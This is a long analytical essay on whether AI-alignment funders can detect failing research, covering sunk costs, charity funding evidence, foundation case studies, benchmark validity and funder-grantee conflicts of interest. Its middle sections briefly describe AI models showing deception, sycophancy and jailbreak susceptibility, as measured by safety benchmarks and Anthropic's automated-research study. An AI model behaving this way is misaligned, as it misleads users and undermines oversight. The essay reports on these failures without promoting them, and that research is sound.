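Money already spent should not count in favour of a project, but it can reduce the amount needed to finish. Suppose a foundation gives a group $1 million to build a set of tests for AI systems, and the money runs out when the tests are half built. Finishing them would take another $1 million, and the foundation would value the finished tests at $1.5 million. Had it known the full cost would be $2 million, it would have declined. Now it needs to pay only $1 million more to get the $1.5 million of value, and the half-built tests are worth nothing to it. Overall, it would lose $0.5 million by finishing, compared with $1 million by stopping.

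So the foundation should pay, assuming it has no better use for the money. This isn't escalation, because the expected results justify the remaining cost. But applicants can predict that the foundation will pay. A group that suspects the work will cost $2 million can ask for $1 million and rely on the foundation to cover the rest. Economists call this expectation a soft budget constraint, a term from János Kornai, who used it for state-owned firms in socialist economies that could count on the government to cover their losses.

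The foundation would do better if it could commit in advance to refusing. A promise alone is not convincing, since everyone can see that the foundation will want to pay when the time comes. In a 1995 model of lending by Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin, having several lenders solves this problem. A lender can make an unfinished project more valuable by supervising it closely, which takes effort. A large lender that will also finance the second stage expects to collect the full benefit, so it supervises properly, and finishing is then worthwhile. A small lender cannot afford the second stage, so a new lender would have to finance it and take part of the proceeds, which gives the first lender less reason to supervise closely.

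Suppose, again with invented figures, that a poorly supervised project is worth only $0.9 million when finished. No new lender will pay $1 million for that, even if they sympathize with the borrower. The refusal is credible because paying would lose money. Borrowers who know that their projects will overrun then have no reason to apply. The same arrangement can drive away slow projects that are worth their full cost, which is a serious drawback for research.

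This argument applies to philanthropy only with changes. Lenders care about their own share of the proceeds, but nobody collects the proceeds of safer AI. A second foundation with the same aims would count the full $1.5 million as a benefit, no matter who paid for the first stage. Two foundations with the same aims and information may therefore be no stricter than one. A second foundation makes refusal more credible if it judges the work differently or has better uses for its money.

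A single large funder also has two ways to be strict. One is to have better projects to fund. If its other grants produce $2 of value per dollar, then spending $1 million to get $1.5 million of value is a poor deal, and applicants know it. This protection weakens when a funder's budget grows faster than its supply of good projects, which is a real possibility at Coefficient Giving's current rate of growth. The other way is to build a reputation for refusing. In the example, each refusal loses $0.5 million of value and each overrunning project it deters saves $0.5 million, so refusing is worthwhile if it deters more than one such project. A funder that most of the field applies to has more to gain from this than a small one. But other applicants must hear of the refusal and understand the reason for it, and an exit grant can obscure both.

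The soft budget constraint also depends on applicants knowing more than the funder about a project's true cost. That is plausible for software or a training course that overruns its budget. It is less plausible when the uncertainty is about whether a method for reading an AI system's goals can work at all, because the researchers don't know that either.

### Telling the explanations apart

Weak feedback can keep a grant going under any of these explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence other than a long series of renewals.

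| Explanation | A new officer takes over | Results turn clearly bad | The funder sets a standard in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Funding ends sooner | The original officer may pay more | Helps if someone else applies it |
| Ambiguous results | Little change | Funding ends | Funding ends sooner |
| Correct reading of weak evidence | Little change | Funding ends | Little change |
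| Soft budget constraint | Little change | Funding continues if finishing is still worth the cost | Helps only if the funder can hold to it |

None of these tests is conclusive. A drop in funding after a change of officer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first officer was protecting a reputation. The officer who made a grant presumably believed in it more than the average colleague did. An officer who starts out 40% confident in a grant should keep funding it longer than a successor who starts at 20%, even if both read the reports the same way and neither cares about reputation.

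A standard for judging results reduced spending in Hantula and Bragger's game, and criteria did the same in Bowen's when results fell short. An officer who already knows the bar for renewal and weighs the evidence correctly should gain nothing from being given a standard, so these findings suggest that some of the extra spending under ambiguous feedback was avoidable. They don't prove it, because a standard can also add information. Someone who learns that a good product earns $5,000 a month knows more about what failure looks like.

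Bias and weak feedback can also occur together, and each then makes the other more expensive. An officer who is reluctant to give up might count every two disappointing reports as one. With the strong reports from the earlier example, this officer stops after four years instead of two and spends $8 million, of which $4 million is escalation. With the weak reports, the same officer stops after 26 years instead of 13, if nothing else intervenes, and spends $52 million, of which $26 million is escalation. An unbiased officer with the weak reports would still have spent the other $26 million, more than three times what the reluctant officer spent with the strong ones, so in this example better evidence would save more money than removing the bias.

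## Do charities that perform badly lose their funding?

Like alignment nonprofits, ordinary charities have no share price, but many produce something outsiders can count, such as meals or houses. They are therefore a rough test of whether funders act on clear results when they can get them. If funders ignore even these counts, better evidence about alignment research may have little effect on their funding decisions.

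### Houses, donations and grants

Habitat for Humanity is a charity whose local affiliates build and repair homes for poor families. *Government Grants, Donors, and Nonprofit Performance* (Coupet and Schehl, 2021) compared the output of 535 American affiliates with their income between 2010 and 2016. The income figures came from tax returns. Output was the total of new homes, renovated homes and repairs in Habitat's internal production reports.

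Coupet and Schehl looked at changes within each affiliate rather than comparing affiliates with one another, because an affiliate in a rich city might build more houses and also attract more donations without either causing the other. This method removes the effect of anything about an affiliate that stays constant. They estimated whether a rise in output one year led to a rise in funding the next, allowing for the previous year's funding and for events that affected every affiliate. They also used local house prices to help predict output, in case local conditions were driving both output and funding.

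After a 1% rise in output, government grants rose by 0.28%. Donations rose by 0.08%, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Donors therefore appear to respond to output less than governments do, though the study doesn't prove that they ignore it. A 1% rise in fundraising spending raised donations by 0.25%.

The contrast is weaker in dollars. The average affiliate received about $109,000 a year in government grants and about $650,000 in donations. On these estimates, building 10% more would bring in roughly $3,000 more in grants and $4,000 to $5,000 more in donations, though the true increase in donations could be close to zero.

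Much of the grant money comes from HUD, the American housing department. Affiliates that want federal money must compete for it every year, report what they have built and commit to raising output by more than 15% over three years. A funder without market prices, like HUD, can therefore still respond to performance if it asks for results and makes applicants compete again. Another possible explanation is that expanding affiliates may simply apply for more grants, since the grants mostly pay for land and related costs. Coupet and Schehl measured the grants that affiliates received, not the ones they applied for.

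The sample also includes only affiliates with government grants, so it is better evidence about how funders adjust their support than about whether they end it. It combines foundations with individual donors, but Coupet and Schehl expect foundations to observe performance more easily, because a single organisation can set reporting conditions that hundreds of separate donors could never agree on. A large alignment funder can set such conditions too, although Coefficient Giving doesn't ask for formal written reports by default.

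Even a count of houses is a crude measure of performance, since Coupet and Schehl's total counts repainting a house as much as building one. Keith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *When Funders Aren’t Customers*, point out that donors don't use the services they pay for, so they can see how many units a charity delivers but not how much good each one does. The researchers used fieldwork at six American nonprofits to build a computer model in which managers impress donors by delivering more units and neglect the staff and systems that would make each unit better. A weak charity can get stuck doing this even when its managers know it holds the charity back.

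### Why charities rarely close

Harrison and Oxley (2025), in *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth*, estimate that new organisations add 4% to 5% to the American nonprofit sector each year, while only 1% to 2% of existing ones disappear. If that exit rate applied equally to all existing nonprofits, 10% to 18% would disappear over a decade.

Charities close much less often than firms. *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector* (Harrison and Laincz, 2011) used tax returns from 1989 to 2003 and found that new charities start small and grow quickly, as new firms do, but are far more likely to survive. People founded charities at a lower rate than service businesses, but so few charities closed that their net rate of entry was nearly three times that of firms.

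A post on Econlib, an economics website, suggests that a high exit rate would be a good sign, because it would mean that donors were moving their money to charities that work. By that reasoning the low rate looks like evidence that donors tolerate failure, but Harrison and Laincz offer an explanation that doesn't depend on inattentive donors. In their model, nobody may pocket a charity's money, and managers can care about things other than profit. The owner of a struggling shop can close it, sell the stock and invest the proceeds elsewhere, whereas the founders of a struggling charity can't keep the proceeds and so have less reason to close it.

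A charity can also lose most of its funding without closing. If it dismisses its staff and continues with a few volunteers, it counts as a survivor even though its funders have given up on it. Other charities disappear for good reasons, such as a merger or the completion of their work. Researchers also typically infer closures from tax filings, and Harrison and Oxley show that missed filings distort the results. Closure rates are therefore weak evidence of whether funders punish poor performance.

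Closures might be more informative in alignment research. A group that spends most of its budget on salaries and depends on one funder can't shrink for long before it has to close. An outsider would still need to know whether it closed because the funder withdrew from failing work or because the researchers left for better jobs.

### What foundations hear about their mistakes

The people who run a charity notice when donations fall, but La Piana argues in *How the Lack of Market Feedback Puts Foundations At Risk* that an endowed foundation has no such signal. It already has its money, so it can survive any number of bad grants as long as it meets legal requirements such as the minimum annual payout. Its grantees are best placed to criticise it, but they tend to flatter it because they want more of its money.

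The Habitat study weakens one side of this comparison, because the donations a charity receives may reflect its fundraising more than its work. La Piana's point about foundations has more support. For *Foundations Embrace Failure* (2011), Cohen questioned more than two dozen people in and around philanthropy, and nearly all thought it almost impossible for a foundation to get honest feedback. One former grantmaker told Cohen that a foundation can spend the required 5% of its assets each year without learning anything.

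Cohen contrasts this with how foundations manage their endowments, where they compare their returns with other foundations' and replace money managers who do badly. The same trustees can be strict about investments and lenient about grants, which suggests that the lack of a similar measure for grants matters at least as much as the trustees' temperament.

But missing feedback can also lead foundations to stop too early. Some of Cohen's respondents complained that foundations expect results too soon and abandon work that needed more time. Neither this complaint nor the one about flattery comes with data on how common the problem is.

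La Piana mentions some partial remedies, such as limiting how long foundation staff can serve and commissioning anonymous surveys of grantees. A term limit could help if officers are defending their own past decisions, although Hewlett's eight-year limit leaves time to renew a three-year grant twice. The surveys measure how well a foundation treats its grantees, and a group whose research is making no progress may still be happy with its funder.

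La Piana's argument only partly fits Coefficient Giving, the largest alignment funder. Coefficient Giving depends on living donors, who can stop giving, and has to persuade the other donors it advises. These donors could act as a check on it, but they would need independent information about its grants.

### Foundations that admitted failure

In 1999 the James Irvine Foundation in California approved the largest programme in its history, an eight-year plan to improve the school results of poor children through after-school activities in five cities. The foundation eventually committed $58 million. *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative* (Walker 2007), a history that the foundation commissioned, describes problems from the first year. In Pasadena, the test site, local groups took longer than planned to agree on goals and roles, and some board members were worried. The staff concluded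 that the programme needed more planning time and more expert help. The foundation went ahead in four more cities. Youth Today reported that it promised each $500,000 for planning and then $2 million a year for six years.

In May 2003 an outside evaluator gave most of the activities low ratings. Far fewer children had enrolled than planned, and they did little that was educational apart from getting help with homework. The cost per child was more than double what public funders would normally pay. By then the foundation had spent over $30 million.

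It then hired Public/Private Ventures, a nonprofit that Walker led, to review the programme. On its advice, the foundation kept the programme but narrowed it to teaching reading and writing to children who were behind. The foundation had already begun cutting each city's budget, which fell from $2 million a year to $1.2 million, and it refused to extend the original schedule. Two years later, four of the five cities had made the change. The work took about $500,000 a year of Public/Private Ventures' staff time.

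Walker doubts that poor results alone would have forced this change. A fall in the stock market had cut the foundation's assets by 20%, which made its most expensive programme an obvious place to save. New research had cast doubt on whether after-school programmes could raise school results much. The foundation also had new executives and board members. Before that, according to Walker, the staff sympathised with their grantees and depended on the programme for their careers, while the board focused more on new grants. One trustee recalled that board members had been too polite to press their doubts as hard as they would have at a company.

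James Canales, who was president when the foundation published Walker's history, had been vice president in 1999 and had helped to design the programme, so the arrival of new leaders who were less attached to it may not explain why the foundation stopped it. So much changed at once that nobody can tell which change mattered most. Walker also acknowledges that he is not a neutral witness, since the foundation paid his organisation both to manage the correction and to evaluate the results.

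Public criticism also prompted the decision to publish. Candid's *Public Crisis and Internal Struggle The James Irvine Foundation* describes how the foundation had been criticized over a former president's pay. Canales said this had made the foundation want to be more open about its decisions.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation recognised its own failure later still. In 1996 it began a programme to reduce poverty in three neighbourhoods around San Francisco, which took ten years and cost more than $20 million. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes* (2007), Canales and Hewlett's president, Paul Brest, wrote that the programme had started without a clear definition of success. Hewlett began measuring results only towards the end, too late to change course. The West Oakland project collapsed early because of mistrust and infighting. The other two neighbourhoods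 gained some lasting organisations and services, but far less than Hewlett had hoped for.

The Hewlett Foundation commissioned two researchers to find out what had gone wrong. It says the researchers heard conflicting but equally plausible accounts from the people involved. Bowen thought this kind of ambiguity could make continuing look reasonable. Hewlett could have reduced it by deciding in 1996 what would count as failure.

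Other foundations have changed their approach after expensive mistakes. Cohen reports that one respondent called an anti-poverty programme at the Northwest Area Foundation a "$100 million mistake". The foundation had been creating new community organisations and went back to funding existing ones. These cases can't show how often foundations recognise failure late, because a foundation that never notices a failure can't report it. Cohen also suspects that many of the failures foundations publish are modest successes.

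Some philanthropic programmes end much sooner. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Failure in Philanthropy*, an essay by Peter Frumkin, describes a programme that the television host Oprah Winfrey announced in 1994. She promised $3 million to help 100 families leave public housing and welfare. By 1996 the programme had spent $1.3 million and served seven families, a shortfall that was clear without market feedback. It later closed, and Frumkin criticises it because nobody published its lessons.

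### Where alignment research differs

The pressures that Walker describes could affect an alignment funder too. Its officers may come to sympathise with the researchers they support and, when busy, may put new grants ahead of old ones. But they should be more willing to stop funding a project, because they more often back someone else's research plan and may have less pride invested in it than Irvine's staff had in the after-school programme they designed themselves.

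Irvine scrutinised its largest programme partly because it had to save money. Alignment funders don't face that pressure because their budgets are growing fast.

The biggest difference for alignment funders is in what they can measure. Irvine could compare enrolment with its targets, and it still took about four years to act. The Rockefeller Foundation got stronger evidence in the 1980s, when it paid for job training for single mothers in four cities. According to Frumkin, evaluators randomly assigned nearly 4,000 women to the training or a comparison group, and found no significant effect on earnings or welfare dependency in three of the four cities. No one can run that trial on a single alignment research agenda, because there is no comparison group of AI systems whose future behaviour would show what the research had prevented.

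The group in the invented case could easily report its number of papers and new staff every year, and a funder could tie renewal to those numbers, as HUD does with houses. But the numbers could keep rising even if the method would never work on large models.

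## Can a funder tell whether alignment research is making progress?

Alignment funders are paying to prevent AI systems from causing a catastrophe, but they cannot observe how much a grant has contributed to that. Counts of papers and staff are more misleading as a result, because funders cannot check them against the outcome they want.

### Why the final outcome gives no signal

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, explain why funders cannot learn from whether a catastrophe occurs. Catastrophes are rare, and human extinction could happen only once, so there are few or no past cases that show what prevents them. If no catastrophe occurs, nobody can credit a particular grant, because the danger may have been smaller than people feared or someone else's work may have averted it. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore doesn't help funders distinguish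 sound alignment research from worthless research.

Campos and Schiff contrast alignment research with the environmental movement, which can measure wildlife diversity, water quality and carbon dioxide emissions. A foundation that pays to clean up a river can find out whether the river is cleaner, though it may not know how much of the improvement it caused. Alignment funders have no agreed measure of whether the risk they care about is rising or falling.

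It can be unclear whether a grant helped or hurt, because work meant to make AI safer can also speed up its development. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that serves the field, closed one of its main programmes over doubts about whether it had done good or harm, and people still dispute Coefficient Giving's 2017 grant to OpenAI for similar reasons. Funders in this field also try to judge what would have happened without their money. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, paying an eleventh may achieve little even if the idea works. An investor can ignore what would have happened otherwise, since shareholders receive a company's profits whether or not a competitor would have built the same product.

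Researchers have a similar problem with their own results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing an advanced AI system directly would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and seeing what it does. Nobody can safely do that, so researchers rely on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about the advanced system. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. They include deciding which research directions deserve resources, a grantmaker's job, among these hard-to-judge tasks.

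### What funders look at instead

Papers and citations show that a group is productive and that other researchers have noticed its work. Both can increase even when a line of research rests on a mistaken assumption, because researchers who share the assumption will publish papers and cite one another. Peer review may catch some errors, but Campos and Schiff note that researchers in the field also share work on forums that have no peer review.

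Adoption by an AI company is stronger evidence, since the company spends its engineers' time on the method and can drop it if it doesn't work. But a company may adopt a method because it improves a product. For example, training a model to give answers that people prefer counts as alignment work and also makes the model easier to sell. A lack of adoption doesn't prove failure either, because companies have little reason yet to use a method designed for much more capable systems.

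Other researchers can assess details that an officer cannot follow, but experts disagree even about existing systems. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* treats current models' behaviour as a sign of serious problems that would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved them. These views are partly compatible, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike as saying that being solvable does not mean the problem has been solved. Still, an officer who consults only one camp may get a confident answer that depends mostly on which camp they chose.

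Training programmes can count their graduates and track where they work. These figures show that the field is growing, but growth helps only if the graduates do useful research that they would not have done anyway. Coefficient Giving may be paying for both the training and the jobs that graduates take at alignment nonprofits, which would make those jobs weaker evidence that the training worked.

If these measures are independent, a group that does well on all of them is a much better bet than a group that does well on one. In the invented case, three years without a decisive result left an 11% chance that the approach works, or odds of 1 to 8. Suppose the officer then learns that other researchers cite the group widely, a company has adopted one of its tools, experts praise it and its former trainees have found good jobs, and that each of these is twice as likely if the approach works. If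 the four are independent, together they multiply the odds by sixteen, to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If all four simply reflect the group's good reputation, they count as one piece of evidence, which only doubles the odds to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of double counting a major danger in alignment research, where studies share methods and assumptions and researchers share biases.

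### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, seem to avoid these problems because anyone can rerun them. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single capability score. They then compared how that score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

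| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on overseeing advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
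| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | -0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Scores on a benchmark like ETHICS tend to rise whenever companies build more capable models, with or without help from alignment researchers. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They suspect that some researchers do it to win grants, though they offer no data on how often.

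The negative correlations can mislead a funder in the opposite direction. Sycophancy scores tend to get worse as models become more capable, so a funder who looks only for rising scores would miss the progress a group may have made by holding the score steady on newer models.

All these correlations compare different models, so they don't discredit a group that applies its method to a single model and raises the safety score while general ability stays the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers, who have abandoned similar norms before, will keep to such comparisons voluntarily, but a foundation could make them a condition of the grant.

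*Frontier Lag* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' study as a model for auditing academic claims about what AI can do. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a benchmark's link with capability can depend on the scoring rule. One benchmark they studied, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an AI agent's actions from unsafe ones. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over both kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, while accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers from Ren and colleagues' 26 models too. Wang and colleagues also calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of 21 models on R-Judge's official score.

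*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. A research group may therefore be able to get the result it wants by choosing its benchmark. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this as their only bias score when they release a model.

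Most benchmarks also look only for familiar problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 170 tested for known kinds of failure and only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues propose several improvements, such as weighting a model's failures by how often users make each kind of request. In their example, the model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also more common, so on their figures the model would produce hateful content about six times as often as self-harm content. Such weighting would bring scores closer to actual harm, but only for harms that people already know how to count.

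*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that, for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment even in principle. A grantmaker can accept that and still learn from testing a group's method, because a renewal decision requires knowing only whether the method does what the group said it would, not how aligned AI systems are overall.

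### Ten failures that researchers can measure

For some alignment problems, checking progress has become quick and cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, that already have public benchmarks. For each failure, five AI agents proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. An attempt's score was based on how much it closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one, averaged over several benchmarks in a way that gave zero if any one of them did not improve. The rules disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. This design avoids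 much of the confusion that Ren and colleagues described, because it keeps the model fixed and checks its general ability.

On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations. But improving a model's score on just one benchmark did not lead to general improvement, so a funder who ties renewal to a single score may be paying for work that does little to improve the model overall.

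Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, also worked on seven of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

This does not show that the agents are better researchers, because they saw their results and could try again, whereas the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it had done. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable.

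The human results are also useful to a grantmaker because a grant application, like the researchers' proposals, is an idea that its author has not fully tested. On three of the seven failures, none of the experienced researchers' ideas scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. Half an hour of training was enough to show this, but it would probably have been hard to tell from the written proposals.

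The tests are also cheap. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a 48-hour search by five agents would cost under $1,000, not counting the computing power for training. A foundation could compare a grantee's method with the result of such a search. Papers have become cheap to write as well. The agents wrote a short one for each of the 1,601 methods they proposed, so funders will probably learn even less from counting papers in future.

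Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered or learned to measure. The title of an earlier version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lacked the important restriction to "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since its model did the research.

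### How long a funder waits for a test

Human groups work more slowly than these agents, but a group that develops a training method for a known failure can still test it many times during a three-year grant. An officer who asks for the results will have good evidence about the method long before the renewal date. The evidence about the group's wider agenda will be weaker, because the group can replace a failed method with another, and sometimes it should. Chen and colleagues also expect feedback on harder failures to be slower. Some may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

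Other methods are for systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have to test them on substitutes. Anthropic reports that automated agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a task that stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can score results on this task quickly, but a funder may renew a grant several times without knowing whether the solution will work for the real problem.

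The invented group is in a similar position. It could try its method on a large model this year, and a failure would count against the approach, but a success wouldn't show whether the method could read the goals of a system that was trying to hide them. This limitation matters less to a funder worried about escalation, because stopping a grant requires evidence of failure, and tests on current models can provide some of that.

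Theoretical work offers the least feedback. Experts can check whether a proof is correct, but must use judgement to decide whether the theorem matters for real AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began working on the dangers of advanced AI in 2005. Campos and Schiff observe that researchers still widely use concepts it emphasised, such as corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it. Ren and colleagues accept that such speculation can help identify possible failures, but conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. A funder could have made seven consecutive three-year grants for this kind of work since 2005 and still have no result that settles the disagreement.

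Even a good experiment may not settle such a question quickly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light travelled. Michelson and Morley's experiment counted against it in 1887, but it also took Einstein's theory of 1905 to persuade physicists to abandon the idea. Those 18 years would span six consecutive three-year grants.

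The claim that alignment funders lack feedback is therefore weakest for work on known, measurable failures. It is stronger for methods aimed at future systems, and strongest for theory whose relevance no available test can settle. A theoretical group's reports may look much the same whether or not its agenda is sound, and in the earlier calculation, even an unbiased officer with evidence that weak took thirteen disappointing years to stop funding. Automation may also push more philanthropic money towards such work, because if AI companies can reduce measurable failures for a few thousand dollars, foundations will have more reason to fund research on problems that nobody can yet measure.

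## What do close ties between funders and grantees do to judgement?

When no test can settle whether a research agenda works, an officer has to rely on people who understand it. In a small field, those people may be friends, former colleagues or housemates of the researchers asking for money. Suppose the officer in the invented case used to work with the leader of the research group and still has dinner with her most months. The officer will hear things over dinner that never reach a written report, such as who is about to leave and whether the leader still expects the method to work on large models, and these may be the best evidence anyone has.

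But the officer also knows that a friend would lose her job if the grant were not renewed. The leader may also be less willing to admit her doubts to a friend who recommends her funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentator's newsletter, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, as saying that the field has effectively one big funder and that "your job is to convince them". A grantee in that position has little reason to volunteer bad news. The friendship can therefore help the officer recognise failure early but make it harder to act on.

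### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented example is a grant from 2017. That March, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the partnership that came with the grant mattered more than the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research.

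Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy counted these informal relationships in favour of the grant because it expected them to help the two organisations communicate. It also considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates for such a partnership, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. It didn't say which advisers it had followed, and it also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. Amodei and Christiano surely knew more about OpenAI than an outsider could, but they also had obvious reasons to think well of it. Outsiders can't tell how much that knowledge and those reasons each affected the decision.

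The plan for reviewing the grant had a similar problem. Open Philanthropy intended to review it informally each year and more deeply before any renewal, asking whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. Karnofsky would have been the best-informed person to answer the second question, but it was partly about how well he had done on the board.

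People still disagree about what the grant achieved. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without the money. They thought OpenAI would probably have raised its next funds and created its for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have run out of money before it was impressive enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. The first participant had looked through messages from 2016 and discussed the grant with Karnofsky, so even this later assessment drew on the person closest to the grant.

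The grant was a deliberate bet on a new partnership, and no evidence of failure preceded it, so it isn't an example of escalation. But it does show how a funder's best information and its most serious conflict of interest can come from the same few people. The newsletter reports that Karnofsky, who is now married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. It found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

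### Conflict-of-interest rules

In August 2017, five months after announcing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationships between its staff and grantees. It also took most of the old disclosures off its website because some seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Investigators still had to disclose these relationships to the colleagues who approved their grants. Open Philanthropy argued that refusing to fund anyone its staff knew personally would mean passing over some of its best opportunities.

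Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* summarises the current rules, which rest on the same view. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships that could matter, including those with relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be to have the investigator tell the other approvers, ask for an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant. The rules apply to renewals as well as new grants. Coefficient Giving now discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, as Karnofsky did, and suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead.

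These rules are sensible, but a small field limits how well they work. The choice of remedy depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, and there are so few AI safety grantmakers that the obvious substitute may know the applicant too. Telling the other approvers about a tie may mean telling only one colleague, since a typical grant needs no further sign-off.

The rules also deal better with relationships that existed before a grant than with ones that develop during it. An officer who has spoken to a research group twice a year for six years may badly want it to succeed without counting anyone there as a close friend. The published examples of conflicts don't include having recommended the previous grant, although according to the theory of self-justification, that could bias an officer's judgement at renewal.

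The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that closed in August 2026, was designed to have close ties to the field it funded. Its outgoing team explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that it relied mainly on part-time managers who spent most of their working lives doing the kind of work they funded. A draft of its conflict rules told managers to withdraw by default from discussing or voting on grants to partners, close friends and housemates, though colleagues could still ask them for information. The draft also considered a case in which the only person knowledgeable about a research area lived with the applicant. If nobody else suitable could judge the application, the fund might still make the grant after careful discussion.

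The fund is distributing up to three quarters of its remaining money under its managers' oversight, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which one of those managers started. Lightcone has waived its 5% in fees on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This removes a financial interest, but the managers are still sending money through a colleague's project. Lightcone Commons uses the S-process, in which recommenders have voted on one another's declared conflicts. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but only the others could fund it.

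A new Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff will take over much of the area the old fund covered. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) says the fund will publish quarterly reports explaining some of its grants, which would give outsiders more to check than they have now. The announcement doesn't mention conflicts of interest.

### The case for scoring rubrics

Jason Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that AI safety funders rely too much on personal judgement. He had a personal stake because he had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed after the main funders turned it down. He said the field prefers research to political advocacy because most grantmakers have research backgrounds. He added that some may be friendly with the researchers they fund, which could bias them without their noticing.

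Green-Lowe's remedy is a written rubric that lists criteria and the maximum points for each. He used rubrics for five years when running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He would let funders overrule the total if they explained why. An officer who wanted to favour a friend would then have to misstate a fact or defend the exception in writing, and Green-Lowe thinks most people who work for charities would find that kind of lying distasteful.

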